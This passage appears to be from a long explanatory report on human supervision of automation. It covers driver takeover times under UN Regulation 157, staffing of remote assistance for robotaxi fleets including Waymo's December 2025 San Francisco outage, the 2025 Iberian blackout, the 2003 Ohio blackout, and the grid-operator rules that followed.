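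The standard deviation describes how much the averages differed from one another. Individual drivers vary more, so adding two standard deviations to the mean does not show that nearly everyone takes over within 6 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the averages left out participants who never responded, the drivers who matter most for safety. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may feel less pressure to hurry because nobody can get hurt.

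In studies that compared drivers with and without a device in their hands, holding one added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time. Drivers were about 1 second faster the second time they faced a takeover, so an experiment that repeats the test can make people look quicker than they would be on the road. Age had no clear effect on takeover time.

Drivers also took longer to take over when they were given more time. The longest average takeover time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, and drivers presumably used some of that time to look around and settle into position. A slow takeover can therefore be careful, and a very fast one may involve dangerously hard steering or braking.

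Drivers can take hold of the wheel well before they have steady control of the car. In a 2014 simulator study at the University of Leeds, Natasha Merat and colleagues switched off the automation and measured how well drivers kept their position in the lane. Drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car, though a sensor in the steering wheel would have recorded a completed takeover for much of that time.

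A driver can have her hands on the wheel and her eyes on a hazard without realising that she needs to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo, reports a test-track experiment in which drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes, with reminders to keep watching. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, although the researchers had explained the system's limits. These drivers seem to have expected the car to handle the object, as it had handled everything else. An alarm that checks only grip or gaze would not have warned them.

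### The UN rule for level 3 cars

The main international rule for level 3 cars is *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiations on vehicle standards. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that these systems drive the car in place of the driver on motorway-type roads.

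While the system drives, it must monitor whether the driver could take over. She must be in her seat with her belt fastened. The car must also have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that she is available, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. If it has not, it warns her, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must prompt her to take over. These checks can detect when a driver is asleep, but they allow a driver who is awake to read or watch a film on the car's display.

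The regulation calls the request a "transition demand". For a planned event, such as reaching a motorway exit, the car must make the demand early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned one, such as missing lane markings or heavy rain, it must make the demand as soon as it detects the problem. UNECE also requires the car to suspend whatever the driver was doing on the built-in displays, but the car cannot suspend what the driver is doing on a handheld phone.

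The car keeps driving after the demand to take over and must intensify the warning within 4 seconds. The driver can take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while she holds the wheel. If she only takes hold of the wheel, the system may switch off once it confirms from her gaze or head movement that she is attentive. Checking for attention is a better test than grip alone, although the drivers on Volvo's track who stared at the obstacle would have passed it.

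If the driver doesn't respond to the demand to take over, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It waits at least 10 seconds after the demand unless it has a severe fault. It then turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A car that held a speed of 130 km/h for the full 10 seconds and then braked at that rate would stop about 19 seconds and 520 metres after the demand. At 60 km/h, it would stop after about 14 seconds and 200 metres.

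### Whether 10 seconds is enough

Many of the experiments behind the 2.72-second average involved urgent hazards, so Zhang and colleagues' statistical model gives a better comparison with the 10 seconds. Its baseline is an average of 2.15 seconds for a driver who hears an urgent request while doing a visual task with her hands free. Multiplying this by the model's effects for a less urgent request, a handheld device and other traffic gives about 5.2 seconds, still only about half of the 10 seconds. An earlier review of 17 studies also concluded that 10 seconds was adequate.

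These figures suggest that most drivers can take the controls within 10 seconds, but not that they can understand the traffic in that time. The Leeds drivers needed much longer, 35 to 40 seconds, to steady their steering. A driver who rushes to take over before the stop manoeuvre starts could be worse off than one who lets it begin.

The car must wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop, and a slow driver can still take over after that. Because the car stops itself if the driver does not respond, the rule is far safer than Uber's arrangement, which had no effective response if the operator failed. But a car that has stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger, because the traffic behind may hit it. The regulation's 2023 amendments allow the car to change lanes, so a suitably equipped model may be able to reach the hard shoulder.

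### Hazards that give less warning

Many hazards on a motorway give far less than 10 seconds' warning, such as when another car cuts in or a load falls from a truck. A driver watching a film could not respond in time, however good the alarm. The regulation therefore requires the car to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver if a collision is imminent.

For a slower vehicle that cuts in, the regulation sets out when the car must be able to avoid a collision:

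**time to collision > speed difference ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds**

The limit is the warning needed to remove the speed difference by braking at 6 metres per second squared, plus 0.35 seconds for the system's delay. If the other vehicle is 20 km/h (5.6 metres per second) slower, the limit is 5.6 ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35, or about 0.8 seconds. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. These times are too short for a typical takeover, so the rule assigns the hazard to automatic protection, as Bainbridge recommended for processes that fail within seconds.

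This answers the objection only for hazards that the car recognises. At Tempe, the sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software did not identify a danger until 1.2 seconds before impact. A level 3 car that made the same mistake would neither brake nor request a takeover, and its driver would have no reason to look up. To reduce this risk, the regulation requires tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety work before approval, and it requires the car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view. But more time for takeover does not help if the car never requests it, so the safety of a level 3 car depends mostly on how well it detects situations it cannot handle.

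### Rules and cars by 2026

The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which largely confined the system to traffic jams. Amendments described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation. The United States is not one of them because it uses a separate system of vehicle standards.

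Carmakers have released few cars under these rules. Honda leased 100 level 3 cars in Japan from 2021, under national rules similar to the UN regulation. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later raised its top speed from 60 to 95 km/h. BMW followed with a 60 km/h system in 2024. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class for the time being, because of weak demand and high costs. The company turned to a more capable level 2 system.

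Level 2 systems are cheaper to offer because the manufacturer can still rely on the driver to watch the road. A separate United Nations regulation treats them as performing only part of the driving task. A driver can now buy a car that steers itself through a city and almost never makes a mistake, but she still has the same job as the Uber operator. She has to notice for herself when the car has missed something, and she isn't guaranteed 10 seconds to take over.

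## Remote staff who supervise driverless fleets

Companies that run level 4 cars as driverless taxis employ people to help the cars from an office, and one person may serve dozens of cars. These workers rarely have to rescue a moving car within seconds, as a driver on board might. Their difficulty is that many cars may need help at the same time.

### Driving, advising and monitoring

A remote driver steers and brakes the car over a mobile link. A remote adviser answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software determines whether and how the car acts on the advice. A fleet monitor watches many cars for trouble that no single car has reported.

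Delay in the link matters most for remote driving. If a signal takes 250 milliseconds each way, the driver sees a picture that is a quarter of a second old, and her command takes another quarter of a second to reach the car. In that half-second the car travels 6.7 metres at 30 mph, or 2.2 metres at 10 mph, in addition to the distance it covers while she reacts.

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff. All seven, including the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), replied by letter. Tesla reported that its staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort, but they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can drive it no faster than 10 mph. Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training when it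 replied.

A quarter-second delay on the link hardly matters when a remote adviser is giving advice, because she needs longer than that to look at the scene. If the car stops until she answers, she is supervising by approval, and the length of the wait depends far more on whether an adviser is free than on the speed of the link.

A person monitoring a fleet remotely can tolerate a short delay because she is looking for patterns that develop over minutes. Losing the connection is worse, because she can no longer see the cars, and one network failure may cut off many of them at once. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that its remote staff monitor the fleet. Waymo's remote agents do not watch the cars and respond only when a car sends a request.

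*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, argues that delay makes advice dangerous too, because the advice may be out of date when it arrives. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no study has found a similar threshold for advice. The companies say that the car checks every suggestion against its own sensors and refuses unsafe ones.

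That check works well if the adviser has missed a cyclist the car has detected, but it is much weaker if the car requested help because it could not resolve the question itself. The NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Markey's office suggested that a slow link might have contributed but offered no evidence, and a wrong answer would have had the same effect without any delay.

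### What the companies disclose

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars ask for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it would reveal little, because the car resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers. That may be true, but an outsider would still need the rate to judge whether the company has enough staff.

Waymo has disclosed that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. This works out to roughly 43 cars per agent, although Waymo treats its actual ratio as confidential. The true average is probably lower, because some cars are always charging or under repair. But some of the 70 agents belong to a specialist team that handles collisions and talks to the police, so they may not be free to answer routine questions.

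Cruise, the General Motors company that lost its California permits in 2023, was more open about how often its cars asked for remote help. That November its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that its cars received remote help 2–4% of the time. The company told CNBC that a car asked for help every four to five miles on average, and that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

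Waymo states in its letter that agents answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average, but it gives no worst-case time. The companies that reported link delays gave typical one-way figures of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Those in the Philippines need a local driving licence, a clean record and good English. Markey's office objects that drivers can get a foreign licence without knowing US road rules. Waymo replies that it teaches agents those rules, certifies them separately for each type of request and recertifies them every six months. Its specialist team works only in the United States. The other six companies employ remote staff only in the United States, and nearly all of those staff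 hold US licences.

Training and working hours vary because each company sets its own. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. None of these workers needs a federal licence like a reactor operator's, and Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance.

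### How many cars one person can cover

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the supervision ratio. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed "fan-out" as a measure of how many robots one person can control. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work before it needs attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person then spends on it:

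**systems per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

During one robot's neglect time, the person helps the other robots. The 1 in the formula adds the neglected robot back to the count. The formula applies equally to someone running several AI agents.

In a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, each car runs for 60 minutes between requests, and each request takes 2 minutes of a person's time. One person can cover 60 ÷ 2 + 1 = 31 cars, so the fleet needs 100 ÷ 31 = 3.2 people, or four in practice. They would be busy about 80% of the time, which looks like sensible staffing.

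Now suppose that 25 of the cars ask for help at the same moment. The four people answer the first four requests immediately, the next four after 2 minutes, and so on. The last car waits 12 minutes before anyone looks at its problem.

| People on duty | Wait for the last of 25 cars |
|---|---|
| 4 | 12 min |
| 9 | 4 min |
| 13 | 2 min |
| 25 | none |

To keep every wait within 2 minutes, the company would need more than three times the staff calculated from the average, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day.

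A lasting disturbance is worse than a single burst, which ends, because it keeps shortening the neglect time of every car it affects. Suppose each of the 100 cars needs help after only 10 minutes of driving. By the formula, one person can cover six cars, so the fleet needs 17 people. If only four are on duty, together they can answer two requests a minute. The fleet settles with about 20 cars driving, four getting help and 76 standing still, and each car waits about 38 minutes for an answer.

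The formula therefore gives an upper limit for calm conditions. It assumes that requests arrive one after another and that a person can switch between cars without losing time. In 2008 Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell tested these assumptions in a simulation of one operator controlling several drones. They added the time a drone spends waiting while the operator reorients, works through a queue or fails to notice that it needs attention. The number of drones the operator could handle fell by up to 67%, mainly because she lost track of what was happening. A 67% cut would reduce the 31 cars in the example to about 10.

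If cars need help 2–4% of the time, the formula gives 25 to 50 cars per person. Cruise had one person for every 15 to 20 cars, which left some spare capacity, but not enough for a day when most of the fleet met the same problem.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. They sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that they may go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

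A fuller account followed in January, when Waymo (2026) answered questions from the California Public Utilities Commission. The San Francisco Chronicle also obtained the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) carried its report. Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
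| From 12 p.m. | Signals fail; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its service is still running |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts that a car is blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire |
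| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 8:24 p.m. | Waymo's chief executive texts that all the reported locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The company at first refused to release the number, claiming confidentiality.

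Few of the cars needed a tow, and an agent could presumably have answered each question within seconds of seeing it. But a car waiting in the middle of a junction isn't in a safe state. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

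City officials couldn't get through to Waymo either. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing in March that her staff had called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and had once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The hotline and the remote agents were overloaded at the same time, so the city could not easily tell Waymo which cars to move first.

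The ratio of staff to cars does not explain the failure by itself. If about 70 agents were on duty that evening and all had worked on San Francisco, each would have supervised about 12 of the 829 cars. By the formula, that looks generous for normal driving. But agents also had to serve other cities, and the outage caused cars to send the same query at one dark junction after another.

It is also uncertain how much of the trouble came from the queue. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reported that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also described a loss of mobile service. Waymo does not mention this in its accounts and blames the surge in requests. This matters because extra agents cannot help a car that has no signal. Waymo told Markey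 that a car can keep driving without a connection until it finds a suitable place to park, and CBS reported that most of the cars did pull over.

### More staff or fewer questions

Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports him. About five hours passed between the first dark signals and the surge in requests, and nearly another hour passed before Waymo suspended the service. The managers who could have taken the fleet off the road had much more time to act than a car stuck at a junction.

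At the March hearing, Waymo said it did not immediately cancel trips because its policy was to get riders to their destinations. The power company had also expected supply to return sooner than it did, which was another reason to wait. Waymo has since added an internal alert for a sudden rise in questions about dead signals. This basic form of fleet monitoring might have revealed the pattern, even though each request looked routine to the agent who received it.

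Waymo's other main change reduces the number of questions cars send to remote staff. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and its director of product management told the hearing that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This works for a fleet of any size, but it removes a human check that Waymo had introduced out of caution, at a time when junctions are more dangerous than usual. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the cars can manage, but Waymo has not published how many of those involved an agent's confirmation.

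Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She argued for this in a Reuters analysis that Cyprus Mail published as *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup staff would help with problems the software has no rule for, which an earthquake would probably cause. They would also need regular practice, since they would otherwise have no experience when a catastrophe happened.

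Zoox described a different safeguard in its letter to Markey. It measures how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available. This keeps the workload within what the staff can handle, provided that Zoox cuts the fleet before the cars get stuck, while they can still reach a depot or a parking space.

The order in which agents answer requests also matters. According to a post published by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, some robotaxis were blocking others, so a company might have to free particular cars first. Agents who take requests one car at a time from a shared pool may work on a car that can't move because another is blocking it.

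### Rules for remote staff

Regulators have tried to control the quality of remote supervision through staff numbers, qualifications or response times, and they have rarely combined all three.

Trial guidelines that China's transport ministry issued in December 2023 allow fully driverless taxis to operate with remote safety officers in zones approved by a city government, with at least one officer for every three cars. The invented fleet, with 31 cars per person, has about ten times as many. China's ratio leaves a large reserve for an ordinary surge, but it is expensive, and it is the same whether the cars request help every five minutes or once a day. If the whole fleet requested help at once, two of every three cars would still have to wait.

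Germany relies on staff qualifications. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch a vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The accompanying ordinance, as adopted in 2022, required a degree in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, or a state technician's certificate, along with a driving licence and special training. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously but must respond without delay when it signals. The law does not specify a response time in seconds or how many vehicles one person may supervise. An engineer may understand a fault better than a former taxi driver, but probably would not have cleared the queue in San Francisco any faster.

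Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle that travels with nobody in charge on board to have a licensed operator, a company responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to regulations and does not itself specify a ratio of staff to vehicles, staff qualifications or a response time. The government has aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

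California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that set response times for companies running driverless fleets. The emergency provisions apply from 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must be able to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The Robot Report adds that if emergency officials order cars to avoid an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. At a March hearing, a San Francisco supervisor compared the 30-second limit with the roughly 50 minutes that city staff had spent on hold.

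These limits apply to calls and orders from emergency services. They do not cover the time a car may wait for an answer from its own company, and the December backlog began with those waits. The California DMV's summary, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, says the state also sets licensing and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants, but it mentions no ratio of staff to cars. The department can now restrict a company's fleet size for safety reasons, so it could limit the number of cars to what the remote staff can handle.

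To use that power well, it would need to know when staff are falling behind, and the new reports may not show this. Companies must report each "vehicle immobilization". California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines this as a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then drives itself away once an agent answers would not count. Under this definition, more than 96% of the stops Waymo logged during the power cut would go unreported.

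## Power grids and the Iberian blackout of 2025

A stalled robotaxi can wait for an adviser, but a power grid has to match supply to demand every second. If it fails to, equipment disconnects to prevent damage, which can cause a blackout. This happened in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), and parts of Spain waited 16 hours for it to return. The collapse took less than 90 seconds. In the half hour before it, the control room had resolved a different problem.

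### The half hour before

Grid operators have to control both frequency and voltage. Frequency is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe, and it falls when generators supply less power than customers use. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the lines and the equipment connected to them without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Operators can lower it by having power stations absorb reactive power or by connecting large coils called shunt reactors.

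Red Eléctrica runs Spain's transmission grid, whose main lines operate at 400 kilovolts (kV). At 12:03 p.m., power began to swing back and forth across the peninsula about once every 1.6 seconds. Such swings can grow until parts of the grid separate, so staff gave them priority. A Spanish government report records what they did.

| Time | Control room's actions |
|---|---|
| 12:04–12:05 | Disconnects four shunt reactors, because the swings have pulled the voltage down |
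| 12:07–12:08 | Connects five spare lines and cuts planned exports to France by 800 MW; the swings fade |
| 12:17–12:24 | Disconnects four more shunt reactors during a second bout of swings |
| 12:20–12:25 | Cuts exports to France again and connects two more lines |
| 12:26 | Orders a gas plant in the south to start, to help control voltage |
| 12:26–12:28 | Connects five shunt reactors, because the voltage is now rising |

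These measures stopped the swings but left the lines more lightly loaded. This raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits. The control room had disconnected eight shunt reactors and connected five, so three fewer were in use than when the trouble began. The gas plant needed an hour and a half to start, but the blackout came seven minutes after the order.

At 12:30 the grid looked healthy, with most voltages between 410 and 420 kV, below the permitted maximum of 435 kV. The government's report describes the voltage as falling at that point, but Red Eléctrica's *Incidente en el Sistema Eléctrico Peninsular Español el 28 de abril* (2025) describes it as still rising. If Red Eléctrica is right, its staff had a last, weak warning and about two minutes to respond.

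### The last 84 seconds

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise across Spain, by 15 kV in 57 seconds at one substation |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
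| 12:33:20–12:33:22 | Automatic equipment cuts off pumps, then customers |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses |

The voltage rise began as large solar and wind farms reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less just when more absorption was needed to hold the voltage down. Some small rooftop systems probably disconnected too. Each plant that then disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage closer to the limit at which the next would disconnect.

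Under the time test in the first section, the first usable sign came at 12:32:00. At about 12:33:18 the voltage rose above the level that plants had to withstand, and according to the government's report, further disconnections were to be expected from then on. The time available was therefore about 78 seconds.

The control room still had a way to lower the voltage. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, about 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was not in use at 12:32. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand and could not connect the rest in time. The presentation doesn't give the time required, but it can be roughly estimated from the log, which shows that the voltage started to climb at 12:22 and staff connected the first reactor at 12:26. A crew expecting trouble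 might have been quicker, but it would have had to recognize within seconds that the rise at 12:32 was unlike the others that morning.

After about 12:32, therefore, only equipment could act. People's best opportunity to act came much earlier. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the expert panel's factual report, describes a generating unit in Andalusia that became unavailable the evening before the blackout. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, then assessed the grid's security in the morning and decided it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. Staff had hours to make that decision, although nothing yet suggested that the margin would matter.

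The European incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, according to a passage from the panel reproduced by gruizlegal (2026) in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)*. Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, so the overvoltage that brought down the grid did not count as a violation.

### Why automatic protection did not save the grid

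Overvoltage protection disconnects a generator when the voltage exceeds a set level for a set time, to prevent damage. Spain allowed its grid to run at up to 435 kV but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. That left almost no gap between permitted operation and mass disconnection. Some plants also had protection set below the required level, or set to act without delay.

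The Granada transformer disconnected while the main grid was at only 417.9 kV. The excess voltage was on the transformer's other side, where the solar and wind farms feed in. Red Eléctrica infers that the device that adjusts the transformer's voltage ratio had not kept up with the rising voltage. The panel's factual report gave no cause for many of the later disconnections. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) describes the panel's difficulty in getting good data from several Spanish companies.

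Automatic load shedding is a defence against falling frequency. Relays in substations measure the frequency and cut off blocks of customers at preset levels, without an order from the control room. A simple formula for the initial fall shows why nobody waits for a person:

**fall in frequency (hertz per second) = 50 × shortfall ÷ (2 × H)**

The shortfall is the share of the grid's power demand that is not being met. H is the number of seconds that the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply the whole grid. Suppose a grid with an H of 4 seconds loses a tenth of its supply. Its frequency falls by 50 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 4), or about 0.6 hertz per second, and after 1.6 seconds it reaches 49 hertz, the level at which Spain starts to cut off customers.

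Spain's scheme first disconnects the pumps that store water for hydroelectric plants, at 49.5 and 49.3 hertz. Then it cuts off customers in six steps between 49 and 48 hertz. On 28 April the frequency fell through all six in 1.44 seconds.

The load-shedding scheme worked as designed, but it can restore the balance only if the remaining generators stay connected. In Spain, generators kept disconnecting because the voltage was too high, and cutting off each block of customers unloaded the lines and raised the voltage further. The panel's simulations indicated that heavier spinning machinery, which slows the fall in frequency, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of the European grid either. Load shedding can also fail simply because generation falls too far short of demand. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how part of the Czech grid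 became isolated with such a shortfall and collapsed at once despite load shedding.

### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed the power stations, arguing that large conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required and that several plants disconnected while the grid's voltage was still within limits. AELEC (2025), which represents large utilities, countered that Red Eléctrica was responsible for controlling the grid's voltage and could have scheduled more conventional plants. AELEC also pointed out that Red Eléctrica had declared in January 2024 that its means of controlling voltage were running out.

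In June 2025 the energy minister, Sara Aagesen, presented the government's findings. She said that the grid had lacked enough capacity to control voltage, partly because of how Red Eléctrica had scheduled the plants and partly because some plants had not done what was required. The state's own rules also contributed, because Red Eléctrica's proposal that renewable plants should respond to voltage was still awaiting approval on the day of the blackout.

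ENTSO-E's expert panel left the question of liability to the national authorities. It found that several large conventional generators fell short of their voltage-control targets, but noted that the rules set no standard for how quickly they should respond and no financial penalty for falling short. Red Eléctrica (2026) claimed that the final report showed no cause attributable to it. This is hard to reconcile with the panel's list of causes, which includes the manually switched shunt reactors that Red Eléctrica operates. Red Eléctrica also points out that the panel did not list the company's scheduling for that day as a cause, and this claim is better supported.

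The panel was not wholly independent of the dispute. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists 49 members, including one from Red Eléctrica and several from the Spanish regulator, though experts from two unaffected grid operators led the panel. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said that Spain's reliance on renewable energy played no role, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* (2025). His claim is fair to the technology itself, since solar and wind farms can control voltage if the rules require it, but the way Spain used them contributed to the blackout.

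### Ohio in August 2003

On 14 August 2003, operators in an Ohio control room had about an hour to prevent a blackout but did not know it. The joint US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the events in its 2004 final report.

Shortly after 2:14 p.m. the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, the company that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. The operators' screens still worked, but no alarm would sound if a line failed. The computer running the software stopped at 2:41 and its backup 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the system at 3:08 without checking with the operators that the alarms were working again.

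A high-voltage line touched a tree and disconnected at 3:05, followed by two more at 3:32 and 3:41. Neighbouring companies and the regional coordinator phoned about odd readings, but the operators gave the calls little weight because their own system showed no alarms. Around 3:42 one of them realised that something was wrong with the computers. By then smaller lines were failing too, and at 4:05:57 a fourth major line disconnected and the failure began to spread out of Ohio. By 4:13 about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario had lost power.

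The regional coordinator might have caught the problem, but its own analysis software was not working for most of the afternoon. An analyst had switched off its automatic updates to fix a fault and forgotten to switch them back on.

The crew at Three Mile Island took an unlit lamp as a sign that nothing was wrong, and the operators in Ohio did the same with silent alarms. Neither group could tell from these signals whether the system was healthy or had failed to report a problem. In Ohio, unlike in Spain, even slow human action could have stopped the blackout from spreading. The task force calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 would have been enough. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW, about 40 times as much.

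### The rules that followed

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards for grid operators. In 2003 it certified operators and had a rule that companies must return the grid to a secure state within 30 minutes. The task force found that FirstEnergy had broken this rule after it lost the first line, but the rules were voluntary, so NERC could not fine the company. Congress passed a law in 2005 to make the standards binding, and the first binding standards took effect in 2007.

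Companies must now staff their real-time control desks with people who hold a NERC certificate. To get one, an operator must pass an examination for her type of work. She keeps it by completing 140 to 200 hours of continuing education every three years, including at least 30 hours of simulations or drills. Unlike a reactor operator's licence, the certificate can move with her to another company. The examination is a written test on a computer, so it measures her knowledge of the rules and of how a grid behaves, but not how she performs when a grid is failing.

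A separate standard covers that gap by requiring companies to work out which tasks their operators perform and train them for each. Those responsible for the most critical limits must also practise emergencies on a simulator or similar technology. After the blackout, NERC had called for at least five days of emergency training and drills a year. In Europe, each transmission company trains and certifies its own operators under a 2017 EU regulation.

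The 30-minute limit applies to the most dangerous operating states, in which one more fault could start a cascade across a wide area. Engineers set a time limit for each of these states, which may be shorter than 30 minutes but not longer. Companies must also assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes, and a separate monitor must alert operators if the alarm software fails. Such a monitor would have helped in Ohio more than any change to the time limit.

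People can work within an upper limit of thirty minutes, but a grid can fail faster than that. In September 2011 the loss of one line in Arizona led to a blackout that reached San Diego 11 minutes later and affected 2.7 million customers. In Spain the limit would never have applied, because the voltage was within the permitted range until the last minute before the blackout.

### Authority to cut off customers

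If everything else fails, an operator can disconnect some customers to keep the electricity on for the rest. This is an unusual authority to give a shift worker. Disconnecting customers is certain to harm them and they will complain, but nobody can show that it prevented a blackout. An operator who needed a manager's permission would have to explain the state of the grid to someone who had not been watching it.

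NERC's standards after 2003 therefore required companies to give operators clear authority to act in an emergency, including by cutting off customers. Later versions place the duty to act on the company and require a plan for disconnecting customers fast enough to help. Many companies also confirm in a signed letter that their operators need no approval from management to act. The task force wanted legislators to go further and protect operators from lawsuits if they follow approved guidelines. It also asked officials to state publicly that cutting off customers in this way is not a sign of failure.

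Operators have hesitated to use this power. On 13 July 1977, lightning disabled several lines that supplied New York City. A dispatcher at the state's power pool repeatedly told the operator at Consolidated Edison, the city's utility, to cut off customers. The operator instead lowered the voltage, which reduces demand a little, and looked for more supply. When he finally tried to disconnect customers by hand, he failed, and the city went dark about an hour after the first strike.

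In Texas, by contrast, the grid operator's decision to cut off customers saved the grid. In February 2021 cold weather shut down power stations across the state, and the operator, ERCOT, ordered companies to start the cuts in the middle of the night. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, still spent 4 minutes 23 seconds below 59.4 hertz, and many generators would have disconnected after 9 minutes at that level. Some homes then had no power for days, and officials counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from the cold.

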